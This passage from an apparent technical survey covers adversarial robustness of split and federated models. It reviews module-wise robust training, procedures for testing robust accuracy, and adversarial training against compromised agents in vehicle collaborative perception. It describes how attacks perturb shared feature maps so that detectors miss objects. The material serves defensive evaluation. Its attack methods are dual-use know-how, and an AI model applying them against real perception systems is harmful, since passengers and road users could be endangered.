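Training each module to withstand perturbed features is useful only if the assembled network withstands perturbed pixels. Both papers call a model (ε, c)-robust at an input if no change of size up to ε raises the loss by more than c. In the two-agent example, the worst change of 0.5 per entry to agent 2's block raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.31, so the head is (0.5, 0.24)-robust to changes in that block.

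*FedProphet* uses the bound on each module's output change as the radius for the next module's input. Suppose every module m except the last turns an input change of at most ε_(m−1) into an output change of at most ε_m. A change to the pixels within ε_0 then becomes a change within ε_1 after the first module, within ε_2 after the second, and so on. If the last module is (ε_(M−1), c_M)-robust, the whole network is (ε_0, c_M)-robust.

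The difficult part is limiting the output changes. Training could penalise them directly, but Tang and colleagues reject this because a device would have to store activations for the clean and the perturbed features together, which doubles the effective batch size. They use the shape of the auxiliary loss instead. A loss is μ-strongly convex in z_m if it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, so moving the features a distance r raises it by at least μr²/2 − g·r, where g is the length of its gradient at the starting point. If the module is robust, the rise is at most c, and r therefore cannot exceed

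g/μ + √(2c/μ + g²/μ²).

*FADE* uses the same expression for the smallest radius at which the next module must train. With g = 0.1, c = 0.5 and μ = 1, the expression equals 1.1.

The guarantee is much weaker in practice. *FADE* assumes strong convexity on the grounds that the auxiliary model is usually a linear layer. But a linear layer with ten outputs depends on at most ten directions in the feature space. The loss is flat along all the others, so μ is zero and the formula gives no limit. *FedProphet* acknowledges this problem and adds (μ/2)‖z_m‖² to the loss, which guarantees some curvature everywhere. Its experiments use μ = 0.00001, because values of 0.0001 and above disturbed training. The limit is then about 20,000 with the same g and c, which is far too large for any network to train against.

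Neither method trains at the radius that the theory requires. For *FADE*, Tang and colleagues searched for the radii that gave the best mix of clean and robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 settled on 3/255 or 4/255 between modules. FedProphet measures how far an attack moves each frozen module's output, averages this over the data and multiplies by a factor that it adjusts during training. It raises the factor when clean accuracy is too high relative to robust accuracy, compared with the previous module, and lowers it in the opposite case. The case for both methods therefore rests on the measured results. These are FedProphet's, for the even mix of devices and a 20-step PGD attack on the pixels:

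| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Caltech-256: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network on every device | 79.7% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 19.8% |
| FedProphet | 77.8% / 59.2% | 45.0% / 19.7% |
| FedProphet without radius adjustment | 79.0% / 57.0% | 60.0% / 10.8% |
| FedProphet with one module per device in each round | 71.7% / 57.2% | 14.7% / 7.9% |

The last row shows the purest form of module-by-module training, which fails on the harder dataset. FedProphet does well on that dataset only because stronger devices train several modules together, which brings their loss closer to that of the whole network. With more weak devices, robust accuracy on Caltech-256 dropped to 14.9%.

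The chain of radii also applies to VFL, where the extractor is the first module and the head is the last. An agent usually has no labels, so it can't train with an auxiliary loss as FADE and FedProphet do. But it doesn't need labels to measure or penalise ‖f_i(x_i + η_i) − f_i(x_i)‖, the distance its embedding moves when its data change. It could do this locally, with the extra memory that requires, and send the server the largest shift it found. The server would then train the head with ε at least that large, and neither the agent's search nor the server's would need a round trip.

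An extractor could keep the shift small by shrinking all its outputs, so the agent should measure the shift relative to the normal spread of its embeddings. Neither paper tested this arrangement, and PGD may miss the worst change to the data. Engineers would therefore still need to attack the assembled system from the raw data to check whether ε is large enough.

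## Testing the trained model, and results for perturbations of limited size

The server attacks every sample during training, which also gives an estimate of robust accuracy. This estimate is too high, because the head has adapted to one attack with a particular loss, step size and number of steps, while a compromised agent can search for longer or in a different way. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find perturbations that the test missed.

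### A test procedure

The engineers freeze the whole model and use samples that played no part in training. They then do the following:

1. Measure clean accuracy, and the accuracy of a system that does without the suspect agent. If robust accuracy turns out lower than accuracy without the agent, removing the agent would be the better defence.
2. Compute a new attack against the trained head, including any normalisation or clipping that the server applies.
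3. Use more steps than training did, such as 100 where training used 10, and start from several random points. Keep the most damaging perturbation found at any step.
4. Run an untargeted attack and a targeted attack on each wrong class. If there are too many classes, target the likeliest and the most harmful ones.
5. Attack each agent. If the threat model allows C compromised agents, attack each group of C and optimise the group's blocks together.
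6. Repeat the attacks at radii from zero to several times the training radius.
7. Train the model again with different random seeds, and report the spread of both clean and robust accuracy.

All the attacks run on the server and use only the head, so a thorough test is practical. With 1,000 samples, ten agents, five random starts and 100 steps, an untargeted test at one radius takes 5 million passes through the head. Adversarial training with ten steps on 50,000 samples for 100 epochs takes 50 million. Also targeting each of the nine wrong classes would bring the test to about as many passes as training.

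How engineers combine the results of attacks on different agents depends on whether the attacker can switch agents between samples. Suppose attacking agent 1 causes errors on 10 of 100 samples, and attacking agent 2 causes errors on 10 others. An attacker who controls one fixed agent leaves 90% accuracy, but one who can switch leaves 80%. Against an attacker who can switch, a sample counts as correct only if the prediction stays correct whichever agent is attacked. The same rule applies to random starts and loss functions, because any attacker can try several and use the best.

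With many agents, there may be too many groups to test them all. Ranking agents by the size of their gradients, as described earlier, is a reasonable shortcut, but the test should also include some randomly chosen groups. When Standen and colleagues used gradients to choose the messages, the receiving agent and the moment of attack, and combined this with new loss functions, attacks became more effective in only half of the thirty scenarios they tested. In vehicle systems, the receiving vehicle may also need testing, since *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter that vehicle's own features.

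Testing several radii matters because a single small one can make even an undefended model look robust. Zhang and colleagues attacked the output of the second convolutional layer in an undefended digit classifier. Accuracy was 98.9% at a radius of 0.01 and 96.2% at 0.03, but fell to 88.6% at 0.05 and 20.6% at 0.10. For a defended model, the same test shows how much protection remains when an attacker slightly exceeds the training radius.

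### Choosing a loss for the attack

Sign steps normally work even when a confident model's cross-entropy gradients are tiny, as explained earlier, but rounding can make them fail. Suppose the three logits are (10, 6, 2) and the first class is correct. The wrong classes have a combined probability of 1.8%. If training multiplies all the logits by ten, the predicted class stays the same but that probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the true class's part of the gradient to zero, so sign steps can go in the wrong direction.

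The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem. If z_(1) ≥ z_(2) ≥ z_(3) are the three largest logits, the untargeted loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, so the loss is −0.5 for both (10, 6, 2) and (100, 60, 20) when the first class is correct. The attack increases the loss, which becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

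In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) compared these losses on adversarially trained image classifiers. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and a pixel radius of 8/255. Their hybrid attack begins with cross-entropy, then switches to DLR, after a few steps that push each sample away from its tenth most likely class. The table gives robust accuracy, with running time in brackets, for networks of the same architecture.

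| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.3% (272 s) | 44.1% (213 s) | 37.4% (648 s) |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.2% (276 s) | 39.6% (216 s) | 32.5% (647 s) |
| Untargeted, hybrid | 67.4% (275 s) | 38.9% (215 s) | 31.4% (648 s) |
| Targeted, DLR | 67.3% (1,938 s) | 38.8% (1,241 s) | 31.3% (3,294 s) |

Attacking with cross-entropy alone overestimated robustness by 3 points with ten classes and by 6 points with TinyImageNet's 200 classes. The targeted attack was the strongest in all three cases, but it took five to seven times as long as the hybrid attack, which came within 0.2 points. Using DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards was less effective, at 69.6% on CIFAR-10.

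These experiments perturbed images, but the losses depend only on the logits, so a server can use them unchanged on embeddings. It makes sense to use the hybrid for the many runs over agents and radii, and the targeted attack for the final figures. DLR is undefined with two classes because there is no third logit. The plain difference between the two logits can replace it, and with sign steps it gives the same direction as cross-entropy, apart from rounding.

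### When the attack is at fault

High robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was poor. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls attacks on shared feature maps the most challenging kind, because the false features have to survive both fusion and detection. Such an attack can easily fail if its settings are badly chosen.

In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their vehicles have different sensors, so each system translates incoming features before merging them. HEAL, STAMP and UniTrans do this with continuous values, while CodeFilling replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a shared codebook. The attacker controls one vehicle and tries to make another miss real objects. The attacker can change each feature value by up to ε times the larger of the receiving vehicle's own value at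 that position and its average value. The table gives average precision at ε = 1 for models without adversarial training. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Attack | HEAL | STAMP | CodeFilling | UniTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 71.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| PGD, 50 steps, one step size for all entries | 82.2 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 29.9 |
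| PGD, 50 steps, step size scaled to each entry's limit | 37.3 | 21.7 | 80.3 | 28.8 |
| Adam, five starts of 100 steps | 27.7 | 13.6 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Trained generator | 20.0 | 6.3 | 70.9 | 12.8 |

PGD did less damage to HEAL and STAMP than random noise when it used one step size for all entries, as in earlier work on vehicles. Most entries in these feature maps are zero, so the average limit is small, and so is a step size based on it. The entries that represent objects have much higher limits, which PGD can't reach in 50 small steps. Every test should therefore include random noise of the same size. If PGD does no more damage than the noise, the engineers should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

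Even with the right step size, PGD did much less damage than was possible. In HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the gradient was zero for over 99% of the entries, because each detection depends only on the features in its own cell. PGD changed only the few cells with nonzero gradients, so neighbouring cells could still detect the same object. The generator, a network that learns in advance to produce perturbations, changed whole neighbourhoods. When Wang and colleagues started Adam from the generator's output, Adam reached 20.9 on HEAL and 6.6 on STAMP, so the earlier failures came largely from poor starting points.

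A head that begins with a fully connected layer, as many VFL heads do, usually has non-zero gradients for nearly all entries, so this problem affects it less. UniTrans also has dense gradients, and Adam beat the generator on it. For feature maps, a learned generator is worth adding to the test. The test should also score the final detections, because on HEAL and STAMP, Adam reached a better attack loss than the generator but removed fewer objects.

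Another warning sign is accuracy that stays level as the radius grows. This usually indicates gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist within the radius but the model's gradients give an attacker little help in finding them. On CodeFilling, none of the PGD variants pushed the score below about 78, even at ε = 5. Here, rounding to codebook entries blocks most small changes. The codebook also gives some real protection, because an attack that could choose any codes still left a score of 68.6.

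More steps or a larger radius can make an attack weaker. On real-world data at ε = 1.5, UniTrans scored 3.2 after one step of PGD, 9.2 after five and 11.0 after fifty. An attacker with a larger radius can use any perturbation that a smaller radius allows, and one with more steps can stop early. Robust accuracy should therefore never rise as the radius or the number of steps increases. If it does, the engineers should use the lowest value found so far.

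### Stored perturbations and missing evidence

A common mistake is to test the defended model with stored perturbations that were computed against the original model. In the two-agent example, agent 2 has weights (2, −1), and its worst perturbation at ε = 0.5 is (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the score by 1.5. Suppose training changes the weights to (1, 1). The two components of the stored perturbation now cancel and leave the score unchanged, so a test that reused it would make the model look completely robust. A new perturbation of (−0.5, −0.5) would still lower the score by 1.

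Perturbations computed on another model make the tested model look more robust than it is. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations with Adam on CodeFilling and applied them to HEAL, HEAL scored 56.8, compared with 27.7 for perturbations computed on HEAL itself. In the vehicle experiments by Tu and colleagues, an undefended model scored 81.3 under a basic transfer attack and 7.6 under a direct one. Resisting simple black-box attacks is also weak evidence that a defence works. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes that systems which share features generally resist such attacks even without a special defence, because of the feature maps from honest participants.

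Average accuracy can also hide the cases in which the compromised agent matters most. In Wang and colleagues' real-world data, replacing the attacker's message with zeros changed clean precision by at most 1.1 points. A head that ignored the attacker's vehicle would therefore lose almost no average accuracy and look almost perfectly robust, but it would miss the objects that only that vehicle could see. In their simulated data, the generator removed 76% of all the objects HEAL had detected and 89% of those visible only to the other vehicles. Engineers should report results for these cases separately, and a VFL system needs the same breakdown for samples in which one agent holds the decisive information.

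### Adversarial training on shared feature maps

Tu and colleagues report the clearest success for adversarial training on embeddings. They tested it on two object detection datasets. For the vehicle dataset, a simulator used real laser scans to reconstruct what other vehicles in the scene would have recorded, giving 46,796 frames for training and 96,862 for validation. The other dataset contains synthetic objects on a table, viewed from several cameras, with 50,000 scenes for training and 10,000 for validation. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box is above 0.7.

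The attacker knows the whole model and changes each entry of one agent's feature map by at most 0.1. During training, Tu and colleagues applied a new perturbation to one agent's features for each sample. The table gives average precision. The vehicle results are for two agents, one of them compromised.

| Training | Vehicles, clean | Vehicles, attacked | Table objects, clean | Table objects, attacked |
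|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.19 | 7.55 | 66.33 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 82.60 | 83.44 | 67.29 | 66.00 |

The attack made the ordinary models almost useless, but the adversarially trained models performed about as well under attack as without one. Adversarial training on images typically leaves a much larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found one of 41 points on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues conclude that recovering from perturbations is easier when several agents contribute. They also report slightly better clean precision, but the 0.4-point gain in the vehicle test could be chance, since the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs.

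With four vehicles, they varied the number of attackers in both training and testing, and let the attackers optimise their perturbations together.

| Attackers in training | No attackers | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

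Training against three attackers lowered clean precision by only 0.4 points compared with ordinary training. Training against two worked nearly as well, even when all three attacked, so in this setting most of the benefit came from preparing the model for more than one false message.

### Why the near-perfect scores need stronger tests

The results with three attackers suggest that the perturbations left most of the information in the messages intact. When three of the four vehicles are compromised, every message the receiving vehicle gets is altered. If the model had learned to ignore altered messages, it would have had to rely on the receiving vehicle's own sensors. Yet it scored 88.51, while two honest vehicles sharing features scored 82.19. The frames behind the two scores may differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that the model still got useful information from the altered feature maps.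 It had learned to use slightly distorted messages, which is easier than learning to reject completely false ones.

The vehicle attack was also weak in that it took only one gradient step per frame, which Tu and colleagues chose to keep it fast enough for live traffic. Each frame started from the previous frame's perturbation, shifted to follow the vehicle's movement. At ten frames a second, the attack took 15 steps in a second and a half, though on a changing scene. An undefended two-vehicle model scored 57.0 when the attack treated every frame separately and 7.6 when it carried the perturbation forward. A tester doesn't have to work in real time and could run 100 steps on each frame from several starting points.

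The trained vehicle model scored higher under attack (83.44) than with the message unchanged (82.60), a direct sign that the attack was not finding the worst perturbation. The cause may be a weak search, random variation or a form of label leaking. The test with table objects is more convincing, because it used 15 steps on each scene and the score fell slightly, from 67.29 to 66.00.

Because the perturbation radius is fixed, some of the recovery may have come from a change in the scale of the features. Training adjusts the model's parameters, apparently including those of the feature extractors, and as explained earlier, joint training can enlarge the features until a fixed perturbation hardly matters. Tu and colleagues' main results don't include the magnitude of the features before and after training, so it is unclear how much this contributed. Repeating the test with a radius proportional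 to that magnitude would settle the question.

Finally, the defence was designed with accurate information about the attack. Training and testing used the same radius and the same limit on each entry, and the best results came from training against at least as many attackers as the test contained. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the threat model. When it is unknown, they turn to other ways of merging the messages, such as taking a median.

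### What happened under other attacks

In a later comparison, *Among Us* (2023), Li, Fang and colleagues trained a detector against PGD on shared feature maps, but the benefit disappeared when they tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack, introduced for images in 2017, is designed to reduce the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class with a small perturbation. The system averages the feature maps of six simulated vehicles, one of them compromised. The PGD attack used a radius of 0.5. The scores are for detections that overlap the true box by at least half.

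| System | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Sharing with honest vehicles only | 81.8 |
| Receiving vehicle alone | 64.1 |
| Ordinary training, PGD attack | 44.2 |
| Adversarial training, PGD attack | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training, Carlini–Wagner attack | 43.2 |

The trained detector did much better under PGD than the receiving vehicle could on its own, so sharing messages was still worthwhile. But it did far worse than the vehicle alone under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it would have been safer for the passengers if the vehicle had ignored every message.

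This counterexample is serious, but it comes from a single scene of 100 frames. Li and colleagues don't give an undefended model's score under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so we can't tell whether the training gave no protection or too little. Besides using a different loss, the Carlini–Wagner attack ran for 30 steps, compared with 15 for PGD, and in its usual form it penalises large perturbations without strictly limiting their size. If some perturbations exceeded the training radius, part of the drop came from their size. Running PGD for 30 steps and applying the same strict limit to both attacks would separate these causes.

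In *Robust Collaborative Perception*, Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues (2025) found some support for adversarial training when combined with a check for agreement between vehicles. They tested two feature-sharing systems on the V2XSet driving data against four kinds of untargeted attack by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The combination did better than either defence alone at different perturbation sizes, and it improved average precision on clean data by at least 5%. Adversarial training alone must therefore have left errors that the agreement check could remove, which suggests that the near-complete recovery in Tu and colleagues' experiments doesn't carry over to every system and attack.

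A combined defence also needs to be tested against an attack designed for it. The attack in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a false feature map consistent with what the receiving vehicle can observe directly, and puts the harmful changes where the vehicle can't check. With perturbations of limited size and no access to the victim's model, it evaded two agreement-based defences at rates approaching 100%. An adaptive attack on the combination that Poibrenski and colleagues tested should use the same strategy, although neither of these two defences is that combination. Lin and colleagues review about a dozen defences, most of which inspect or compare messages, so there is much less evidence about adversarial training.

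Training against too narrow a set of attacks may also be a problem for agents that learn their own messages. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* argues that simple adversarial training may make a team of agents generalise less well. It proposes training the team against a set of learned attackers, which cooperate to disrupt its coordination and can alter each communication channel differently. A server with several agents could do the same by varying the loss, the number of steps and the group of compromised agents during training. The final test would still need at least one attack not used in training, since Li and colleagues' detector looked sound until they tested it on such an attack.

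## Training against perturbations of unlimited size: results and reasons

The successes described so far all depended on a limit to how far an agent could change its embedding. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training without such a limit, as a baseline for CoPur, their defence against compromised sensors that may send any numbers at all. In their harder test, one compromised agent made the adversarially trained heads wrong on most samples. PGD training is part of the reason, and the data present another obstacle that no defence can remove.

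### Datasets, agents and training

NUS-WIDE contains photographs with text features, and the task is to classify each one as "buildings", "grass", "animal", "water" or "person". One agent holds 360 image features, another holds the remaining 274, and the other two hold 500 text features each. ExtraSensory, the source of the sitting-detection task above, contains one person's phone and watch recordings. Its ten agents hold the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, the watch's accelerometer and compass, location, audio, the phone's state, the surroundings (such as light and air pressure) and the time of day.

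The targeted attacker chooses the false block that minimises the loss on a wrong label, with no limit on the block's size. Liu and colleagues therefore left the projection step out of PGD, both in the attack and in adversarial training. The training details come from *Supplemental Material for CoPur*.

| | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 10 |
| Numbers in each agent's embedding | 60 | 32 |
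| Training samples | 60,000 | 1,721 |
| Test samples | 1,000 targeted, 10,000 untargeted | 465 |
| Compromised agent | Half of the text features | Time of day |
| Attacker's target label | "Grass" | The opposite of the true label |
| Targeted PGD, in training and in the test | 50 steps of 0.1 | 30 steps of 0.5 |
| Untargeted PGD, in training only | 10 steps of 0.1 | 30 steps of 0.1 |

Whole-vector and block-wise training used the same step sizes and numbers of steps. Liu and colleagues trained a matching defence for each kind of attack, so the heads tested against the targeted attack had been trained on targeted perturbations.

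The untargeted test didn't use PGD. It used what they call a feature-flipping attack, in which a compromised agent reverses the sign of its honest embedding and enlarges it:

h_i → −A · h_i.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the head, the labels or the other agents' data. The results below are for an amplification A of 10.

| Attack by one agent | Training | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
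| Targeted PGD | Ordinary | 4.5% ± 0.3 | 40.4% ± 16.9 |
| Targeted PGD | Whole-vector | 8.0% ± 1.9 | 19.8% ± 34.1 |
| Targeted PGD | Block-wise | 7.3% ± 1.2 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Feature flipping | Ordinary | 68.4% ± 17.5 | 69.6% ± 8.8 |
| Feature flipping | Whole-vector | 80.8% ± 2.5 | 78.9% ± 6.8 |
| Feature flipping | Block-wise | 80.8% ± 2.5 | 71.1% ± 5.7 |

### The targeted results

On NUS-WIDE, adversarial training gained about three points, which is almost no protection. Even the few per cent of accuracy that remained may not reflect robustness. If the test includes photographs whose true label is "grass", the model would still get those right under an attack that made it label every image "grass".

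On ExtraSensory, the adversarially trained heads did worse than the undefended one. With block-wise training, every prediction was wrong in every run. With whole-vector training, the spread of 34.1 points is larger than the average score, so the runs must have differed widely. For example, three runs that scored 59%, 0% and 0% would give almost the same average and spread.

These failures occurred even though the test used the same number and size of steps as the heads' targeted training. In the vehicle experiments by Tu and colleagues, a similar match between training and testing produced nearly complete recovery.

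The published description does not specify whether the attack was recomputed for each defended head. If it wasn't, the true robust accuracy is probably lower than reported, since perturbations made for another model usually do less damage. Either way, the training failed. The 0.0% is easier to explain if the attack was recomputed, because old perturbations would have had to fool the new head more often than the head they were made for.

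It is also unclear whether each step used the sign of the gradient, which affects how far the attack could move an embedding. Liu and colleagues write the attack with an ordinary gradient and a "learning rate", which suggests plain gradient steps.

### Why the untargeted results look better

The table doesn't establish that untargeted training works and targeted training doesn't, because the two were tested differently. Heads trained on targeted perturbations were tested against PGD, which uses the head's own gradients to find a damaging block, while heads trained on untargeted perturbations were tested against a fixed recipe that doesn't depend on the head.

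Without adversarial training, the heads' accuracy on NUS-WIDE was 4.5% under PGD and 68.4% under feature flipping. Most of the gap between the "targeted" and "untargeted" rows therefore existed before any defence was applied.

The comparison is even clearer on ExtraSensory, which has only two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. The 40.4% is therefore a valid measurement of the undefended head's untargeted robust accuracy, and it is much lower than the 69.6% from feature flipping. Since the attacks have the same goal, the difference must come from how they search.

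Feature flipping is weak because it chooses a direction without using the direction's effect on the score. In the two-agent example from earlier sections, agent 1 contributes 1 to the score and agent 2 contributes 1.5. If agent 2 flips its embedding and multiplies it by ten, its contribution becomes −15 and the score falls from 2.5 to −14. But if agent 1 contributes 1 and agent 2's honest block contributes −0.5 on another positive sample, the same attack changes agent 2's contribution to +5 and makes the model more confident in the correct answer. PGD would have lowered the score in both cases.

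A fair comparison would test both kinds of trained head under both attacks, with the same steps in training.

The gains against feature flipping may still be useful, since a faulty sensor might well send values with the wrong sign or scale. Whole-vector training gained 12 points on NUS-WIDE and 9 on ExtraSensory, but the spreads are wide, so the evidence is thin. On NUS-WIDE, the whole-vector and block-wise figures have the same average and spread to the last decimal. They match again, at 69.2% ± 5.6, in a test where agent 1 also sends nothing. Two separately trained heads are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

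Adding attackers removed much of the benefit. On ExtraSensory, Liu and colleagues increased the number of agents that flipped their embeddings tenfold, and the accuracy of the whole-vector head dropped sharply with more than two such agents.

### Possible causes of the scores below the baseline

*Supplemental Material for CoPur* says adversarial training is weak because it doesn't exploit the overlap between agents' information or the fact that only a few blocks are false. This explanation fits whole-vector training better than block-wise training, which perturbs one block at a time and so does train the head on inputs whose other blocks are honest. It also doesn't explain why adversarial training would make a head perform worse than one with no defence. At least three explanations are possible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

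One possible reason is label leaking, described earlier. Without projection, the perturbation may become much larger than the honest embedding, and a head that learned to read the true label from the perturbation would be extremely sensitive to large values in a block. An attacker who knows the new head could use that sensitivity to cause a wrong prediction. Multi-step attacks usually prevent label leaking, so this explanation would need checking.

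The attack may also have moved the embeddings farther for some heads than for others. With plain gradient steps, a head with larger weights produces larger steps. For a linear head, T steps of size η can move a block by at most about Tη‖w_i‖, where w_i holds the weights on that block, and so can lower the score by at most about Tη‖w_i‖². Doubling the weights would quadruple the largest possible drop. The undefended head's 40.4% might then be partly due to the attack stopping too early, which could be tested by running the attack on that head for ten times as long. If the steps used gradient signs, this explanation mostly doesn't apply.

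Training may also have gone wrong in some runs, since ExtraSensory has only 1,721 training samples and the perturbations were large. Block-wise training kept clean accuracy at about 80%, so the heads hadn't simply collapsed. A head that gave every sample the same answer also couldn't have scored 0.0% on a test set with both classes, so the agent holding the time of day could control the answer on every sample, in either direction.

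The results with missing sensors are inconclusive. When agents 7 and 8 also sent nothing, the whole-vector head's score under the targeted attack rose from 19.8% to 35.3%. When agents 1 and 7 sent nothing, it fell to 10.7%. These changes could be due to chance, since the spreads were between 18 and 35 points. The block-wise head's score stayed at or near zero throughout.

### The hidden radius

The training attack is still bounded without the projection. If it starts from the honest embedding and takes T sign steps of size η, no entry can move by more than Tη, so Tη acts as an implicit radius.

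| Training | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
| Untargeted | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 |

In the NUS-WIDE system, a change of 6 to one entry of an agent's output is larger than any change covered by a targeted training run. Engineers could take more steps to cover larger changes, but any finite number of steps covers changes only up to some limit, and a compromised agent can exceed that limit.

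The two-agent example shows what happens beyond the boundary. Agent 1 sends (1, 0) with weights (1, 0), and agent 2 sends (1, 0.5) with weights w_2 = (2, −1). Suppose adversarial training has cut agent 2's weights to a tenth, so w_2 = (0.2, −0.1). The honest score is now

1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.15.

A change of 5 in each of agent 2's entries lowers the score by 5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.5, to −0.35, so the prediction still flips. Cutting the weights by another factor of ten would only increase the size of the change needed to flip it.

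| Agent 2's weights | Agent 2's honest contribution | Honest score | Change per entry that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.15 | 1.15 | 3.8 |
| (0.02, −0.01) | 0.015 | 1.015 | 33.8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | No change is enough |

With any linear head, agent i can flip a prediction with score s by changing each entry of its block by slightly more than |s|/‖w_i‖₁, where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the head's weights on that block. This amount is finite unless all those weights are zero, so a linear head is safe from an unlimited attack by agent 2 only if it doesn't use agent 2's block.

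If the engineers know that only agent 2 might attack, they can disconnect it, but usually any agent might. Reducing the weights on agent 2 makes agent 1 more dangerous, because an attack from agent 1 then needs a change of only 1.15 instead of 2.5. Protecting against both requires setting all the weights to zero, and the head then produces the same output for every sample.

With plain gradient steps, the hidden radius depends on the head, which makes it harder to see. With w_2 = (0.2, −0.1), fifty plain steps of 0.1 can lower the score by at most 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, where 0.05 is the squared length of w_2. The score stays at 0.90 or above, so the head appears robust, but fifty sign steps of the same nominal size flip the prediction. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the head's weights until the simulated attack hardly moves the representation. A stated radius with a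 projection step avoids this, which is a good reason to keep the projection even when the real attacker faces no limit.

A larger hidden radius also makes it harder to train against perturbations within that radius. Suppose M agents matter equally to a linear head, and every honest entry has size 1 and supports the true class. If each agent contributes one unit to the score, an attacker who can change every entry of one block by ε reduces the score to M − ε. The score is −1 with four agents and a radius of 5, and −5 with ten agents and a radius of 15. This is only an illustration, since the real embeddings may have had a different scale, but it shows how training can still fail when the test uses the same radius. If no setting of the weights lets this kind of head withstand the perturbation, more training won't help.

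### Heads with ReLU layers

Most heads aren't linear, and a nonlinear head could in principle use an agent's normal messages but ignore ones that look extreme. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) examined whether ordinary image classifiers behave this way far from their training data. They proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network, which applies max(0, x) between linear layers, almost certain of some class.

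The proof rests on the shape of these networks. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and on each region it is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. Someone who travels outwards along a ray must therefore run out of new regions and stay in the last one. There the logits are

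z(αx) = αVx + a,

where V and a are fixed and α measures the distance travelled. If one row of V gives a larger product with x than the others, that class's lead grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The condition is that no two rows of V are identical.

This result concerns rays from the origin, which scale the whole input, but a compromised agent can change only its own block, so the argument needs a small extension. Let u be a direction that is zero outside agent i's block, and let s be the score of one class minus the score of another. As α grows, the path h + αu again ends up in a single region of the head, where s changes at a constant rate r(u).

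This rate is the same for every sample. A ReLU head has a maximum steepness K, so for any two honest embeddings h and h′,

|s(h + αu) − s(h′ + αu)| ≤ K‖h − h′‖

at every distance α. Two quantities that grow at different rates would eventually move further apart than this fixed amount, so the rates must be equal.

In a two-class system, if r(u) is positive for some direction u in agent i's block, the agent can push every sample into the first class by moving far enough along u, whatever the honest agents send. If r(u) is negative, the agent can push every sample into the second class. One sufficiently large message in the right direction works for every sample, so the agent doesn't need a new search for each one. Only a head whose score levels off in every direction of the block can resist an unlimited attack on both classes. With more classes, the same applies to the difference between any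 two logits.

Feature flipping moves an embedding along a ray of this kind, in the direction −h_i. As the amplification grows, the head eventually predicts the class whose score grows fastest in that direction. That class may be the correct one, which would explain why a very large flipped embedding can leave many predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues varied the amplification from 1 to 20 on ExtraSensory with three compromised agents, and accuracy under the baseline defences fell significantly as the amplification increased.

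A ReLU head can be built so that its score levels off. If c is an agent's contribution, the expression

max(0, c + 1) − max(0, c − 1) − 1

equals c between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that. Suppose three agents each contribute 0.8 and the head adds the results. The honest total is 2.4. One agent can lower its own part to −1 but no further, so the total is still 0.6 and the prediction is safe. In the outer regions of this head, the rows of V are identical as far as the compromised agent's entries are concerned, so it falls under the exception in the theorem.

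Ordinary training gives little reason to expect such a head. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network, and considered how training could enforce them an open question. PGD training penalises a slope only at points the attack reaches, so a head can be flat within the hidden radius and still rise or fall without limit beyond it.

Hein and colleagues also tested how far from the training images the effect of a related kind of training extends. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images. They used PGD to search for the most confidently classified image within 0.3 of each one, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that image. They then multiplied fresh noise images by a growing factor α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The table gives the median α over 10,000 trials.

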